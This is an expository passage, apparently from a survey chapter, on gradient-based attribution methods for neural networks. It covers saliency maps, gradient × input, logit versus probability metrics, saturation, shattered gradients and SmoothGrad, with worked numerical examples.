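An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 numbers. We could estimate its gradient by raising each number slightly, running the network again and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. This takes 150,529 evaluations, including one for the original image. If each evaluation takes 10 milliseconds, this method takes about 25 minutes, while a gradient that can be computed in the time of five evaluations takes about a twentieth of a second. For 1,000 images, the times are about 17 days and 50 seconds.

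The estimates are also less accurate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, in a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, that a small step increases the rounding error and a large one increases the approximation error. Griewank notes that even the best step loses half the significant digits. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, that leaves three or four digits out of about seven.

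Other methods test what happens when features are absent. Some try every subset of features, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but the number of subsets of 150,528 features has 45,314 digits, so any method of this kind has to sample subsets or group the pixels.

| Procedure for one image and one logit | Evaluations of the network |
|---|---|
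| Gradient | about 5, by Griewank's limit |
| Covering each 16 × 16 patch in turn | 197 |
| Changing each number in turn | 150,529 |
| Trying every subset of the numbers | $2^{150{,}528}$ |

As the second row shows, saving computation is not always a strong reason to use gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and measured how the classifier's output changed. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, this would take about two seconds at the speed assumed above. For a sentence of twenty words, deleting each word in turn takes only 21 runs. This approach also directly measures the effect of removing something, which a gradient can only estimate. The savings in computation are therefore a strong reason to use gradients when there are thousands of things to score or thousands of inputs to explain, and a weak one otherwise.

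### Other practical reasons

The same backward pass also gives a derivative for every activation inside the network. Simonyan and colleagues studied a network with a layer of 4,096 neurons, and switching off each one separately would take 4,096 runs. The backward pass saves computation in a similar way for attention heads and other components of language models, which researchers often want to examine on many prompts.

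Gradients are also convenient to compute, because training needs them and every major deep-learning framework therefore supports them. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on gradient methods, since the user does not have to change the model. It is a strong reason for people who have the weights. Someone who can only send text to a company's model and read the reply cannot run a backward pass, but can still delete words and see how the reply changes.

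Some methods explain a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the original. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, who introduced gradients as explanations of individual predictions, had to use one for classifiers that output a label without a probability. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), they acknowledge that two classifiers that assign the same labels therefore get the same explanation, even if they work differently. A network's own gradient avoids this problem because it is the derivative of the model under study, so there is no error from imitation. It accurately describes how the model responds to very small changes in its input, but those may not be the changes that matter.

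The gradient also doesn't depend on how a program computes a function, unlike the path weights discussed earlier. A network could compute $x$ directly or as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the derivative is 1 both ways. (The exception is $x = 0$, where a program that sets ReLU's slope to 0 gets 0 for the second form.) Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, list this property, called implementation invariance, among the requirements for any attribution method. Lacking it is a good reason to reject a method, but having it is a poor reason to trust one, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would also have it. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy all the usual axioms and still be useless. Some of those axioms, such as completeness, hold for integrated gradients but not for the plain gradient.

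Of these reasons, only the analogy with a linear model concerns what the scores mean. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights. Nielsen and colleagues begin with this analogy, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but point out that it breaks down for a deep network. The analogy gives reason to expect gradients to be informative where the network is nearly linear, but researchers still have to check how far that region extends.

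### From rounding errors to explanation vectors

Long before anyone used gradients to explain a classifier, Seppo Linnainmaa used them to find out which steps of a calculation mattered. He was a student in Helsinki, and his master's thesis of 1970 was about rounding errors. By Griewank's account, the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. If each intermediate result $u_i$ has a small error $\delta_i$, the error in the final result is approximately

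$$\sum_i \bar u_i\, \delta_i$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the derivative of the final result with respect to $u_i$. A backward pass gives all these derivatives, so it shows where an error would do the most damage. This is sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result responds to changes in what goes into it. Rounding errors are tiny, so derivatives suit the problem well. Someone who asks why a network saw a dog in a photograph is usually interested in larger changes.

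Researchers had also studied the sensitivity of statistical models and expert systems, often by removing a data point or a piece of evidence. For neural networks, however, Baehrens and colleagues found that earlier work ranked inputs by their usefulness over a whole dataset. They wanted a separate explanation for each prediction. For a classifier that gives a probability $p(x)$ of the positive class, they defined the explanation vector at an input $x_0$ as the gradient of that probability:

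$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry means that slightly raising that feature would make the positive class more probable, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

Their main test used 6,512 chemical compounds that had been tested in the laboratory for whether they cause DNA mutations. They described each compound with 142 numbers, each counting how often a particular molecular substructure occurred in it. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a smooth probabilistic model with an explicit formula for its gradient, on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations, and nine of these had mostly positive gradients. The tenth occurred in very few compounds. All five substructures known to counteract the harmful ones had mostly negative gradients, and their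 average rank was 138 out of 142.

The vectors also differed between kinds of compound, which a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroids that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids. This is consistent with a 1983 finding by chemists that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides.

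The agreement on 14 of 15 substructures is real evidence because the chemical knowledge was independent of the gradients. Such agreement would be surprising if either the model or the gradients were badly wrong. But most of it concerns averages over many compounds, which can be right even if individual explanations are wrong. A molecule also can't gain a hundredth of a substructure, so the gradient doesn't determine what the model would predict for a real altered molecule. The classifier was a smooth function of 142 features, and the result may not carry over to a deep network with thousands of ReLUs and 150,528 inputs.

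In another experiment, Baehrens and colleagues moved images of handwritten digits along their explanation vectors to see whether a 2 would turn into an 8, or an 8 into a 2. Some images changed class, but others never did. The researchers already saw that a gradient can be zero where a feature clearly matters, such as at the centre of a cluster, where the probability peaks.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to deep image classifiers in 2013, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique. They took the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the image and displayed it as a picture, called a saliency map. Since each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, they needed a way to reduce these to one score. They used the largest absolute value:

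$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $S$ is the logit and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of channel $c$ at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The map doesn't show which channel a pixel's score comes from, or whether brightening that channel raises or lowers the logit. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.5, and so does one with derivatives of 0.5, 0 and 0. If the channels are in the usual order of red, green and blue, the first score comes from green, where brightening lowers the logit, and the second comes from red, where brightening raises it.

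Simonyan and colleagues read the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the logit most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object. They displayed maps for randomly chosen test images, averaging each map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. To locate objects, they used the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the least salient 30% as examples of the background in a standard program that separates the two by colour. They then drew a box around the largest connected region that the program labelled as the object.

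In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this procedure had an error of 46.4%, using a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which had trained on the locations of objects, had an error of 29.9%. The group's own entry from the previous year had also used location data, but its error was higher, at 50.0%.

The result shows that the gradients contained information about where objects were. It is weaker evidence about why the network chose a class, because the colour program helped locate the objects and the score depended on finding the whole object. Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A correct explanation of that classifier would highlight the snow and score badly in a localisation contest. Later researchers devised tests aimed more directly at the model's behaviour, and saliency maps had mixed results on them.

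### Use in 2025 and 2026

People used gradients despite doubts about their reliability. In 2023, Du and colleagues called the faithfulness of gradient methods contentious and cited studies from 2020 and 2022 that had relied on them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still treats gradient and backpropagation methods as one of the main families of attribution. Several other methods in the survey also use gradients. Integrated gradients averages them along a path, and Grad-CAM uses them to weight the activations of a late layer in an image network. This is good evidence that gradients remain central to attribution research, but little evidence of how many people use them, because Sarpong and Commey chose papers for their place in a classification rather than to measure popularity. They ran their searches in early 2025 and mostly covered work up to the end of 2024.

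A method's popularity does not show whether its scores are right. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreements often come from assumptions that users rarely see, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state its assumptions.

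## What does a gradient say about a prediction, and on what assumptions?

A gradient predicts how a model's output would change if its input moved a very short distance. For a function $f$ that is differentiable at $x$, a direction $v$ of length 1 and a distance $\epsilon$, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$f(x+\epsilon v) = f(x) + \epsilon\,\langle \nabla f(x), v\rangle + o(\epsilon)$$

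The term $o(\epsilon)$ is an error that shrinks faster than the step. Take $f(a,b) = ab$ at (3, 2), where the gradient is (2, 3). For a step of 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the gradient predicts a rise of 0.36, and the actual rise is 0.3648. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.0048 to 0.0012.

Du and colleagues interpret the gradient counterfactually, as a way to make a best guess, using only a linear approximation, about the output if we moved the input slightly in a direction $v$. In attribution, $v$ usually points along one coordinate. A derivative of 5 then means that if this coordinate moved slightly and the others stayed fixed, the output would change by about five times as much. A derivative near zero means that small changes to the coordinate should have little effect, but large changes could still have a large one.

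They also describe the derivative as approximating the effect of raising the feature by one, which is only safe if one unit is a small change. For pixel values between 0 and 1, one unit is the difference between black and white. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a saliency map more strictly, covering only infinitesimal changes made to each pixel independently. Such changes are impossible in an ordinary 8-bit image, where the smallest step is one of 256 brightness levels.

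### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, not how much of the output is due to that feature. For example, the model $3a - 2b + 1$ has sensitivities of 3 to $a$ and −2 to $b$ everywhere. At $(a, b) = (2, 1)$, the natural contributions are 6 from $a$ and −2 from $b$, which add up with the constant to the output of 5. At $(0, 1)$, the sensitivity to $a$ is still 3, but $a$ contributes nothing.

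Some researchers score each feature by its squared derivative. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) notes that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the output, so they are not directly related to the amount of evidence for a class. In the linear model, the scores are 9 and 4 whatever the inputs and output. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues reserve the word "attribution" for methods whose scores add up to approximately the output.

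The usual bridge between the two ideas is gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. The Taylor approximation gives the reason for doing this. If we use the gradient at $x$ to predict what would happen if every feature went to zero, we get

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For the linear model at (2, 1), the terms 6 and −2 add up to 4, which is the difference between the output there, 5, and the output at zero, 1. For $f(a) = a^2$ at $a = 3$, gradient × input is 18, but the output differs from the output at zero by only 9. Sarpong and Commey write that the scores add up correctly only when $f$ is linear. The scores also add up correctly for a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying all its inputs by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, $\max(0,\,3a-2b)$ at (2, 1) has scores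 of 6 and −2, which add up to its output of 4.

Sometimes people want to know how sensitive a prediction is to its inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares the gradient to adjoint sensitivity, which weather forecasters use to find the initial conditions that affect a forecast most. The paper computes gradients for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles around one of two lobes and sometimes switches to the other. The gradients were weak on each lobe and strongest near the region between them, where a small change can determine which lobe comes next. This agrees with what mathematicians already knew about the equations. The same gradients would be a poor measure of how much each variable had contributed to the current forecast.

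### From a large gradient to an important feature

People often go straight from "this feature has a large gradient" to "this feature was important to the decision". Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The metric is differentiable at this input.
2. The change we have in mind is small enough for the linear approximation to predict its effect.
3. The coordinates and their units are meaningful, so that we can compare one derivative with another.
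4. It makes sense to move one feature while the others stay fixed.
5. The metric stands for the decision we want to explain.
6. We want to know the total effect over all paths through the network.

Differentiability rarely fails in practice, since an input almost never lies exactly on the kink of a ReLU. The premise about small changes often fails, most obviously through saturation. The premise about the total can mislead us when paths cancel, as they did for $y$ in the earlier example. The other three premises concern which quantity we differentiate, and they can fail even when the linear approximation is perfect.

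### Units and zero points

Suppose a model computes a score of $5h + 0.1w$ from a person's height $h$ in metres and weight $w$ in kilograms. The derivative for height is 50 times as large as the derivative for weight. If we record height in centimetres instead, a coefficient of 0.05 for height gives the same scores, but the derivative for weight is now twice as large as the derivative for height.

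Gradient × input avoids this problem. Converting height from metres to centimetres multiplies its value by 100 and divides its derivative by 100, so height scores 9 and weight scores 7 in either unit. But gradient × input depends on where the scale has its zero. If a model's derivative with respect to temperature is 0.1, which is the same in Celsius and kelvin, then a temperature of 20 °C scores 2, while the same temperature in kelvin, 293.15, scores about 29.3.

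Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to show how the choice of zero point affects gradient × input maps. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second one for pixel values from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. Both networks gave the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and the same gradients, but their maps differed. A pixel with the value 0 always scores zero, so black pixels score zero in the first encoding and white pixels score zero in the second. The researchers then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard image, again adjusting the biases, and the checkerboard appeared in the map for a digit.

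They conclude that a method is unreliable if a harmless shift can change its scores. Another reading is that the two maps score the digit against different references. Setting every pixel to zero produces a black image in one encoding and a white one in the other, so the scores should differ. On this reading, the method is usable as long as the zero point is a sensible reference, but the map doesn't show what the reference was. The checkerboard is a poor reference, and a user who didn't know about the shift could be badly misled.

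Comparing derivatives is reasonable for pixels because they share a unit, but activations inside a network often don't. If a query and a key are the single numbers 4 and 3, their product is 12, and its derivative is 3 with respect to the query and 4 with respect to the key. If we double the weights that produce the query and halve those that produce the key, the activations become 8 and 1.5 and the product is still 12, but the derivatives become 1.5 and 8. Multiplying each derivative by its activation gives 12 for both activations, before and after the change.

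Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how much this kind of rescaling affects rankings of attention heads. The rankings used the gradients of the heads' weights, which the rescaling changes in a similar way. Kim ran 66 tests on text classifiers, checking each time that the predictions stayed the same. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling was still in the top three afterward. In the most extreme pruning test, two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier differed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove, and the pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%. Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem because they are implementation invariant.

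### One score for a token

The dimensions of a token's embedding are not interpretable, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, so it is hard to know what a separate score for each of them would mean. Taking the length of the gradient is only one way to get a single score per token, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) cites earlier studies that used at least four ways between them. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient with respect to it is (3, −4):

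| Way of combining the derivatives | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length ($L_2$ norm) | $\sqrt{9+16}$ | 5 |
| Sum of absolute values ($L_1$ norm) | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Mean | (3 − 4)/2 | −0.5 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 3 × 1 − 4 × 1 | −1 |

The gradient's length is the fastest rate at which moving the embedding could raise the output. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the token supports the prediction or counts against it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient × input, summed over the embedding's coordinates. A score of −1 means that, to a first approximation, the output is 1 lower than it would be with an embedding of zeros. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also interprets the dot product as a derivative. A model can look up an embedding by multiplying its embedding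 table by a vector with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and the dot product is the derivative of the output with respect to that 1.

The mean has no such justification. We could rotate all the embeddings and adjust the next layer's weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. A rotation that takes the gradient from (3, −4) to (5, 0) takes the embedding from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.4). The gradient's length is still 5 and its dot product with the embedding is still −1, but the mean of its coordinates changes from −0.5 to 2.5. The aggregated derivative that Du and colleagues define for a whole token has the same problem. For the ordinary gradient, it is the sum of the coordinates, which this rotation changes from −1 to 5. The sum of absolute values also changes, from 7 to 5.

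The order of operations also matters when the metric is the difference between two logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the standard version, which takes the gradient of the difference and then its $L_1$ norm. If the two logits have gradients (3, −4) and (4, 3), each gradient has a norm of 7, and subtracting the norms gives 0. The gradient of the difference is (−1, −7), which has a norm of 8. With dot products instead of norms, subtracting before or after gives the same result.

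None of these scores describes an edit someone could make to a sentence. A model has a finite list of tokens, so no other word is arbitrarily close to the current one. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) gives this as the reason people usually look at the length of a word's gradient and ignore its direction. We can still estimate the effect of a real substitution by taking the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings. Replacing (1, 1) with (2, 1) should change the output by about 3, and replacing it with (1, 2) by about −4. But these estimates may be poor because the steps are not small. The length of 5 refers to a movement in the direction (0.6, −0.8), where there may be no word.

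Another solution is to replace the coordinates with a direction that people understand. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) finds a vector in a layer's activations that is meant to represent a concept, such as stripes, and computes the directional derivative of a logit along it. The result is one number, which is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". This interpretation assumes that the vector really represents the concept.

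### Holding the other features fixed

The features that a partial derivative holds constant may never stay constant in reality. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every example in the data, perhaps because someone entered the same measurement twice. The following models then make identical predictions on all the data:

| Model | Gradient | Rate of change when both features rise together |
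|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (11, −10) | 1 |

The gradients differ because they measure what would happen if one feature changed without the other, which never occurs in the data. They are accurate, since the models do behave differently on such inputs. But nothing in the training data favoured one of these behaviours over another, so the difference may only reflect chance in training.

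Photographs are a less extreme case. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together, and changing one alone usually produces an image that no camera would take. Researchers call the set of plausible inputs the data manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) splits a gradient into one part that points along the manifold and another that points away from it. In the table above, the manifold is the line where $x_1 = x_2$, and the part along it is (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. For real images, the manifold has to be estimated with another neural network, so the accuracy of the split depends on that network.

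Even a derivative that correctly describes how an input affects a model's prediction may not show how changing that input in the real world would affect the outcome. Imagine a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of death partly from the number of medicines they take. Sicker patients take more medicines, so the derivative of predicted risk with respect to that number may well be positive. Entering a smaller number would then lower the predicted risk, but taking the medicines away from the patient could kill them.

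Even if we only care about the prediction, a change in the world can affect several inputs at once. In the model $3a - 2b + 1$ again, if raising $a$ by 1 also causes $b$ to rise by 2, the prediction changes by 3 − 4 = −1, although the derivative with respect to $a$ is 3. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal in this sense only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that people rarely state these assumptions, which hold even more rarely.

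### What if the metric is a logit?

Simonyan and colleagues, like many researchers after them, computed saliency maps from the logit of a single class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that such a map may tell us nothing about how the model chooses between classes. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, because the new factor cancels:

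$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every input can have very different logit gradients.

The gradient of a logit can give importance to an input that has no effect on the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model has two logits, $S_1 = 2a + b$ and $S_2 = a + b$. Each logit has a gradient of 1 with respect to $b$, so a saliency map for either class would give $b$ some importance. But the difference between the logits is $a$, so the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which does not depend on $b$. Adding $99b$ to both logits would raise the gradient with respect to $b$ to 100, and subtracting $b$ from both would reduce it to 0, without changing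 any prediction.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. When they used the altered model's logits to make Grad-CAM heatmaps, the maps highlighted the top left corner, whether the picture was of a football, a maze or a dog. The maps made from probabilities were the same as for the original model. Further training would not undo the change, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has a derivative of zero with respect to the added term.

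This alteration is deliberate, and it doesn't show that ordinary networks have large shared terms. The last layer of a typical image classifier may add little to such a term. Plain gradient descent changes each class's final weights in proportion to the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. These differences add up to zero, so the average of the classes' weight vectors stays at its random initial value. With 1,000 classes, that average is usually small, so the gradient of a logit is close to the gradient of that logit minus the average logit. Other training methods may not keep the average fixed. The objection also doesn't apply to a model that predicts a single quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, because it has no softmax to cancel a shared term.

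### Logits as densities

If logit gradients could have been anything, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that starts from a different interpretation of the logits. We can define a joint probability density for images and classes by

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total 1. Working out the probability of each class given the image then gives back the usual softmax. If all the classes are equally common, the logit $S_c(x)$ is the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant, so

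$$\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c)$$

On this interpretation, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows how to make an image more typical of dog pictures, which differs from making it look more like a dog than a cat. In the two-logit model, raising $b$ makes an input more probable under both classes, and only $a$ helps distinguish the classes. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the probability the model assigns to each image without changing how it classifies them.

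They hypothesise that logit gradients look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which pushes the logit gradients towards the gradient of the real log density. The real density is unknown, but a mathematical identity replaces it with quantities that depend only on the model. In effect, the method pushes the implicit density to peak at each training image. Another version used anti-score-matching, which does the opposite. A third penalised large gradients.

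To check the implicit densities, Srinivas and Fleuret changed random inputs step by step to raise one class's logit, then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class in the results.

| Version | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
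| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

They then tested the gradients as explanations by replacing the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measuring how much accuracy fell. The versions trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, and the anti-score-matching version did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. But the versions also differ in smoothness, and on the generated images the gradient penalty worked at least as well as score matching, even though it doesn't target the density. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a better density from that of smoothness.

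In a second test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four versions to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs of the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised versions were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without. Srinivas and Fleuret count this in favour of those gradients as explanations. It could also mean that a good map of where objects usually are does well on this test, whichever model the map comes from.

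Another of their results fits poorly with the hypothesis as an explanation of ordinary networks. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so the density was not a good model of the data. They acknowledge they can't explain why normal training would align the density with the data. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients if possible, and otherwise to use models trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

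Srinivas and colleagues revised the hypothesis in 2023. They distinguished the signal, the parts of an image that help to identify the class, from distractors such as an irrelevant background. In the two-logit model, $b$ would be a distractor. They proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class, point only along the signal. They then compared the gradients of trained networks with the density gradients from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As they trained networks to be more robust to small changes in the input, the similarity between the two sets of gradients rose and then fell. At the peak, the networks were still accurate but much less sensitive to changes that led away from the data manifold.

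This account fits the evidence better, since it explains why smoothing helps and why too much of it hurts. It also limits what we can expect from the gradients of ordinary networks, which in these experiments were more sensitive to changes away from the manifold than along it. But the comparison with a diffusion model is indirect, because nobody has access to the ideal classifier's gradients.

### Logit differences and log-probabilities

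We can answer the argument about shifted logits simply by choosing a metric that the shift doesn't affect. Subtracting one logit from another cancels $g(x)$. The shift doesn't change probabilities or their logarithms either, so their gradients stay the same. In the two-logit example, the gradient of $S_1 - S_2$ is (1, 0), and at $a = 1$ the gradient of $\log P_1$ is about (0.27, 0). Both gradients correctly give $b$ a score of zero.

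The reply succeeds against the shift, but it leaves us with a choice between metrics that can disagree. The gradient of a log-probability is a weighted sum of comparisons with every class:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \sum_j P_j\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j)$$

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, "wolf" 0.09 and "cat" 0.01. One feature affects only the logit difference between dog and wolf, and a second affects only the difference between dog and cat, each with a gradient of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of "dog" is then 0.09 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second. If the probabilities of "wolf" and "cat" were swapped, these values would be swapped too. The log-probability therefore mostly explains why the model preferred its answer to the closest competitor, while a logit difference explains a comparison the user has chosen, so the right metric depends on the purpose.

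Another problem is that the gradient of $\log P_c$ approaches 0 as $P_c$ approaches 1, because the other probabilities approach 0. In the two-logit model at $a = 10$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is about 0.00005, although $a$ alone determines the prediction. The gradient of the logit difference is still 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, but accept that logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. They also tried log-probabilities, and with few exceptions the maps looked much like those for probabilities.

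Some experimental evidence favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on models with a planted trigger, a pattern that makes the model predict a particular class. Gradient methods gave considerably different results for logits and probabilities, and they located the trigger better with logits. This shows that a metric with a sound theoretical justification can still do worse in practice. It doesn't refute the argument about the shift, because nobody had added a large shared term to these models. The comparison also didn't include logit differences.

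A better metric also doesn't protect the gradient from tiny ripples in the function. Srinivas and Fleuret show this for the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, too little to notice in the model's predictions, but can change its derivative by as much as 10.

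## What happens when the change in question is not small?

A gradient describes a function only near the current input, and the change we want to explain may have happened somewhere else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network has a single input, $x$, and its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. The output at $x = 2$ is 1 higher than at $x = 0$, and $x$ must account for the whole difference. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and so is gradient × input.

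The gradient is right about small changes, because moving $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. It fails only when used to predict the effect of changing $x$ to 0. Researchers call this saturation. The output has levelled off, so the gradient is near zero even though the feature affected the output.

### Saturation in a trained classifier

Each input to a ReLU network switches some ReLUs on and others off, and the network is linear across any region of inputs that share the same pattern. The example has two regions, with a slope of 1 below $x = 1$ and a slope of 0 above it. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change that stays within the region, however large, but it contains no information about other regions. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth. A change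 big enough for a person to notice may therefore cross many of them.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on 30 random photographs to find out how common saturation is. All the pixel values were multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, which was raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30 images, and for most of them by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax was not solely responsible.

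A feature's gradient may be large early in training and shrink once the network has learned to use the feature. If so, the features that the network handles best may have small gradients.

In one photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues tested, GoogLeNet gave "reflex camera" a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The network therefore did not need those areas, and the gradients were a poor guide to what it relied on. The test is direct, but it covers only one image.

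### Shattered gradients

Saturation makes gradients too small. In deep networks they can also change erratically from one input to the next, which Balduzzi and colleagues call shattering. They studied networks with random initial weights that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The derivative changed gradually across inputs when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, and its value at one input could hardly be predicted from its value at the previous one.

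Bauer's formula helps to explain this. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the sum of the weights of the active paths, meaning those on which every ReLU is on. Suppose each input switches on half the neurons in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons in common. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is active for one input and a fraction $(1/4)^L$ is active for both. Random weights make different paths uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar, and their correlation is

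$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers this is about 0.001.

Skip connections greatly slow the decline. With skip connections and a common form of normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales down what each layer adds. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured gradients on real images from CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. As depth increased, the gradients came to resemble noise much faster in the networks without skip connections.

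However, the theory applies before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) studied a trained network. They added a tiny amount of noise to a photograph and followed the derivatives with respect to one pixel along the line from the original to the noisy copy. The derivatives changed significantly, although the two images looked the same to a person and the network classified every image on the line correctly.

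### Averaging over nearby inputs

Smilkov and colleagues propose taking the average gradient over many noisy copies of the input, a method they call SmoothGrad:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result measures how the output would respond, on average over inputs like this one, to a small change in a feature. With enough samples, it approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$.

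Averaging helps with the earlier ripple, $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$, whose derivative can be as large as 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spreads the samples over many peaks and troughs, so with enough samples the ripple's derivatives average out to almost zero. An average of 50 samples would typically still be off by about 1, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 samples.

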